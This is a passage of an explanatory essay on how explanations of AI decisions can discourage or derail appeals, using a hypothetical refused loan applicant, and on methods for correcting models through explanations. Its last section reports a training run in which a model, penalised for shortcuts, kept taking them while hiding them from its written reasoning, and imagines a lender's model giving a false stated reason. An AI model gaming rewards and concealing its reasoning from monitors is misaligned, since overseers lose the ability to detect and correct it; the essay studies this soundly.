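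Earlier experiments had similar results. Ansems, van den Bos and Mak, in *External Attributions May Moderate Reactions to Procedural Justice in Legal Contexts*, asked 239 people to imagine being the defendant at a criminal hearing. The results supported the idea that fair treatment increases trust in the authorities and makes people less likely to protest their decisions, though the effect may have limits. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones, and that a hearing and a more interpretable decision narrow the gap. People seemed to prefer human judges largely because they believed them to be more accurate and thorough. If so, an explanation could make an AI ruling seem fairer by making it seem more accurate, even when the ruling is wrong.

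The Dublin participants imagined their cases and reported only what they intended to do. Someone who has lost a real case has more at stake, but she also faces fees, forms and deadlines. Nobody seems to have counted real appeals with and without explanations, so we can't tell how many appeals a fall of 0.8 points would prevent.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users contest online platforms' decisions, such as removing a post or suspending an account. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and that the platforms overturned around 30% of them. That is almost 50 million reversals, in line with the figure in the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These totals don't separate automated decisions from human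 ones, and 30% isn't the error rate for all decisions, because people mostly contest the ones they think are wrong. Still, when nearly a third of challenges succeed, discouraging people from making them can leave many mistakes uncorrected.

### Where a challenge can stop

In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) divides an idealised challenge into six steps, from discovering a harm to resolving the dispute. The table applies these steps to Ana, whose explanation can hinder each one.

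| Step | What should happen | What the explanation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering the harm | Ana realises that the refusal may have wronged her | She thinks the refusal is correct and sees no wrong |
| Getting an explanation | The bank gives the reasons for the score | She learns about her income but not the postcode |
| Considering a challenge | She decides whether she has a case | She thinks 34,000 euros is modest and gives up |
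| Making her argument | She presents facts or objections | She can argue only about her income |
| Hearing the defence | The bank or its system justifies the refusal | It defends the use of income, which she never disputed |
| Resolving the dispute | Someone upholds or changes the decision | The reviewer considers only her income |

Diakopoulos distinguishes disputes about facts from disputes about norms. An applicant who is refused a loan can say the bank has the wrong figures, or accept the figures and argue that a norm of fair lending should outweigh the bank's policy. Ana's explanation prompts only a dispute about facts.

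Having a language model write the defence is risky because it could produce a persuasive, otherwise sound argument for refusing Ana that gives her income as 24,000 euros instead of 34,000. Diakopoulos argues that AI systems can't and shouldn't referee these disputes. He also reports a proposal that an operator who settles a challenge needs both access to the reasons meant to justify the output and the authority to act on them. Ana's officer has neither if the bank hides the penalty and requires the officer to follow the score.

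People whose challenge is blocked can sometimes challenge something else instead. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case Pi and colleagues trace over fourteen years, people receiving Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, disputed cuts that followed from a budgeting formula. When the state of Idaho said the formula was a trade secret, the plaintiffs argued that the state had given them no meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts. In 2017 they secured a promise to replace the formula, but the state still hadn't fully introduced the replacement in 2026. Where the law requires a faithful explanation, Ana could similarly challenge the explanation itself before she knows what it leaves out.

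### Records a reviewer needs

The bank can test its refusal of Ana only if it can reproduce it. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the settings or the thresholds. Different companies may also hold different parts of the record. Suppose Ana's bank retrained its model six months after refusing her and kept only the new version. If that version gives her 0.53 even with the wrong income, the bank can lend to her, but it can't find out why the old version refused her or who else it treated the same way.

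For a decision like Ana's, the bank would need to keep:

- the details the model received, and where each one came from
- the exact version of the model, its settings and the threshold
- the score and the explanation, with the method that selected the stated reason
- what the officer saw, what she checked and the reason she gave

The explanation belongs on this list because without it nobody can tell later which applicants the bank misinformed. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which concerns AI in public services, adds that organisations should record who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action.

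Disputes with online platforms show how a review fails without evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, can review a platform's decision only if it sees the content in question. In most account suspensions, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply it, according to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026). Courthouse News reports that by the end of March 2026, the centre had received enough evidence to assess fewer than 150 suspensions fully. It had issued more than 7,000 default decisions, which are made in the user's favour because the platform hasn't provided the evidence.

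A similar rule for lenders would give them a reason to keep good records. It would do less to uncover mistakes, because a default decision doesn't show what went wrong. The rule also needs enforcement. RTÉ reports that the centre knew of only a "handful of cases" in which platforms had complied when it wanted harmful content removed.

### Reviewers who repeat the mistake

Even with complete records, a second officer who sees the same score and the same sentence may refuse Ana again. Suppose each officer has an even chance of noticing that the recorded income is wrong. If their chances are independent, the mistake gets past both of them only a quarter of the time. But if the first officer missed it because the sentence seemed reasonable, the second will probably miss it for the same reason, and it will get past both closer to half the time. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI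 Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist question for employers about whether more than one person oversees each case, but a second person helps much less if both depend on the same explanation.

Experiments on overreliance and studies of human oversight give reason to expect this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to decide pretrial cases with and without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that Sele and Chugunova found human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations.

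An organisation's attitude to its software can add to the problem. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical caseworker who uses Avola, a decision-support tool, with out-of-date information about a citizen. The tool is only supposed to advise and the caseworker has the final say, but she misses the mistake because her organisation treats legal automation as objective and free of error. A reviewer from the same organisation would probably share that attitude.

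*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies. Reviewers can make their own judgement before they see the recommendation, and give a written reason whether they agree or disagree. Managers can check a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping and limit workloads so that reviewers have time to think. Ana's reviewer would then look at her payslips before seeing the score and the sentence, though she might still not learn about the postcode penalty.

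Which cases reach a reviewer also matters. *Beyond accuracy* makes this point about systems that send only some outputs to people, and it applies to complaints too. If the bank reviews a refusal only when the applicant objects, applicants whom the explanation persuaded never get a review.

### Correcting more than one decision

If Ana's challenge succeeds, the bank can correct the decision, the data, similar past decisions, the explanation or the model, but making only one of these corrections leaves something else wrong.

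| What the bank corrects | What changes | What can stay wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | An officer overrules the refusal and Ana gets the loan | Her file still says 24,000 euros |
| The data | Her recorded income becomes 34,000 euros and her score 0.51 | The postcode penalty, and other files with the same fault |
| Similar past decisions | Other applicants get a new decision | The model treats future applicants as before |
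| The explanation | It now mentions the postcode | Her score is still 0.46 |
| The model | The penalty disappears and her score is 0.52 | Her recorded income, and all earlier refusals |

If the bank has kept its records, one database search can find every applicant refused because of the postcode penalty. The penalty subtracts 0.06, so these are the refused applicants with a penalised postcode and a score of at least 0.44. Wrong incomes are harder to find because someone has to compare each file with the evidence, although a known cause, such as a faulty import from another system, would narrow the search.

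A new explanation matters most to people who have already acted on the old one. Some of them decided not to appeal because they believed their income was the only problem. The bank would have to write to them again and give them another chance to appeal, because improving the text for future applicants doesn't help them.

Organisations often prefer the smallest correction. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care for nearly half of the Medicaid recipients it assessed. Pi and colleagues report that the state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs and paid some of what it owed them while resisting an audit of the algorithm. The state abandoned the system only after lawsuits and a public outcry. By contrast, the UK government withdrew its algorithm for A-level grades and corrected the results within the same year, 2020. The harm was obvious, the government was clearly responsible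 and teachers' assessments were available as a replacement.

Broader changes can also come without a remedy for the people who complained. The chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors' access to its chats before any of the individual lawsuits against it had ended. Pi and colleagues studied publicly visible disputes, so their cases probably attracted more pressure than an ordinary loan refusal would. A bank that quietly gives Ana her loan may face no demand to do anything else.

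### Correcting a model through its explanations

The bank could remove the postcode penalty from its weighted sum by deleting one number. Complex models have no single number that can be deleted to remove such a penalty, so researchers have developed ways to change a model by correcting its explanations.

In 2017 Ross and colleagues proposed adding a person's objections to the training itself. People mark the inputs that shouldn't matter, and training then penalises the model for being sensitive to them:

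> quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × squared influence of the marked inputs

An input's influence here is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and λ sets how much the objection counts. Suppose Ana's bank marks the postcode, whose weight is *w*, and prediction error grows with the square of the distance between *w* and −0.06, the weight that best fits past loans. Training then minimises (*w* + 0.06)² + λ*w*², which is lowest when *w* = −0.06 / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, the postcode lowers Ana's score by 0.03 instead of 0.06, so she scores 0.49 with the wrong income and is still refused. With λ = 9, it lowers her score by only 0.006, so she scores 0.514 and gets the loan.

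Teso and Kersting's (2019) method lets people correct a model one case at a time. The model shows a person its prediction and a LIME explanation. If the prediction is right but the reason is wrong, the software adds copies of the case to the training data, varying the irrelevant detail and keeping the correct answer the same. A bank could train a model to ignore postcodes by copying the file of someone who had repaid a loan and giving each copy a different postcode.

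Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, build the explanation into the model. One part of the model estimates features that people have names for, such as whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs, and another part predicts the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. If the model detects bone spurs where a doctor sees none, the doctor can correct the estimate, and the prediction changes immediately. The correction applies only to that prediction, so the model may make the same mistake on the next X-ray.

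All three methods depend on faithfulness. If LIME's explanation leaves out the postcode, the person checking it sees nothing to object to and approves it. The method of Ross and colleagues measures sensitivity to small changes, so a complex model can pass at its training points and still respond to larger changes. In a concept bottleneck model, the estimate for "bone spurs" may also carry other information about the image, which then affects the prediction but is labelled as bone spurs.

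The people giving corrections can also make errors. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) examines whether the order in which people see cases affects their responses.

More recent methods accept corrections in ordinary language. *Talking Back* (2025), an overview of the field, gives the example of a doctor who explains why she prefers one diagnostic explanation to another. Her reasons may combine the patient's history, symptoms and treatment, which she couldn't express by marking inputs. The main difficulty is getting the system to retain and learn from what she writes.

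*FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reduces a language model's mistakes without retraining it. The method groups the mistakes by similarity, selects typical ones and checks whether a written explanation of each leads the model to the right answer. It then summarises these explanations and puts the summary at the start of every later prompt. The method beat ordinary chain of thought on three benchmarks and removed up to 83% of the mistakes chain of thought left.

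FLEx depends less on faithfulness because it tests whether an explanation corrects the model's answer. The explanation doesn't have to describe how the mistake arose. But someone has to know the right answer first, and the bank rarely knows which refused applicants would have repaid. FLEx also leaves the model unchanged, so the mistakes can return if someone removes the summary.

After a model is corrected, people need explanations of how it behaves now. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests whether language models can provide them. The researchers remove a cue from a question, record whether the model's answer changes, and train the model to predict such changes. This training also alters the model's behaviour, so they compare its later explanations with both its original and its new behaviour. The explanations tracked the new behaviour, even though the training examples described the original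 model. This is encouraging, but it applies only to cues that someone has already thought to test.

### When training changes only the explanation

A correction can also make an explanation less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which are tricks that earn a high score in training without doing the task properly. The penalty was meant to affect what the model did, but it accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too.

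Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During it, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone reading the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

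In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in shortcut use, because models can also learn shortcuts from other parts of their training.

Ross and colleagues' penalty applies to a quantity calculated from the model, so a model that computes a simple weighted sum can reduce the penalty only by giving the input less weight. A language model, however, can reduce a penalty on its written reasoning just by writing something else. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

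Ana's bank would run the same risk if it used a language model and trained it not to cite postcodes. The model might stop using postcodes in its decisions, or it might keep penalising them and write "The applicant's income is too low" instead. To find out which, the bank would have to change the postcodes in a set of files and compare the decisions.
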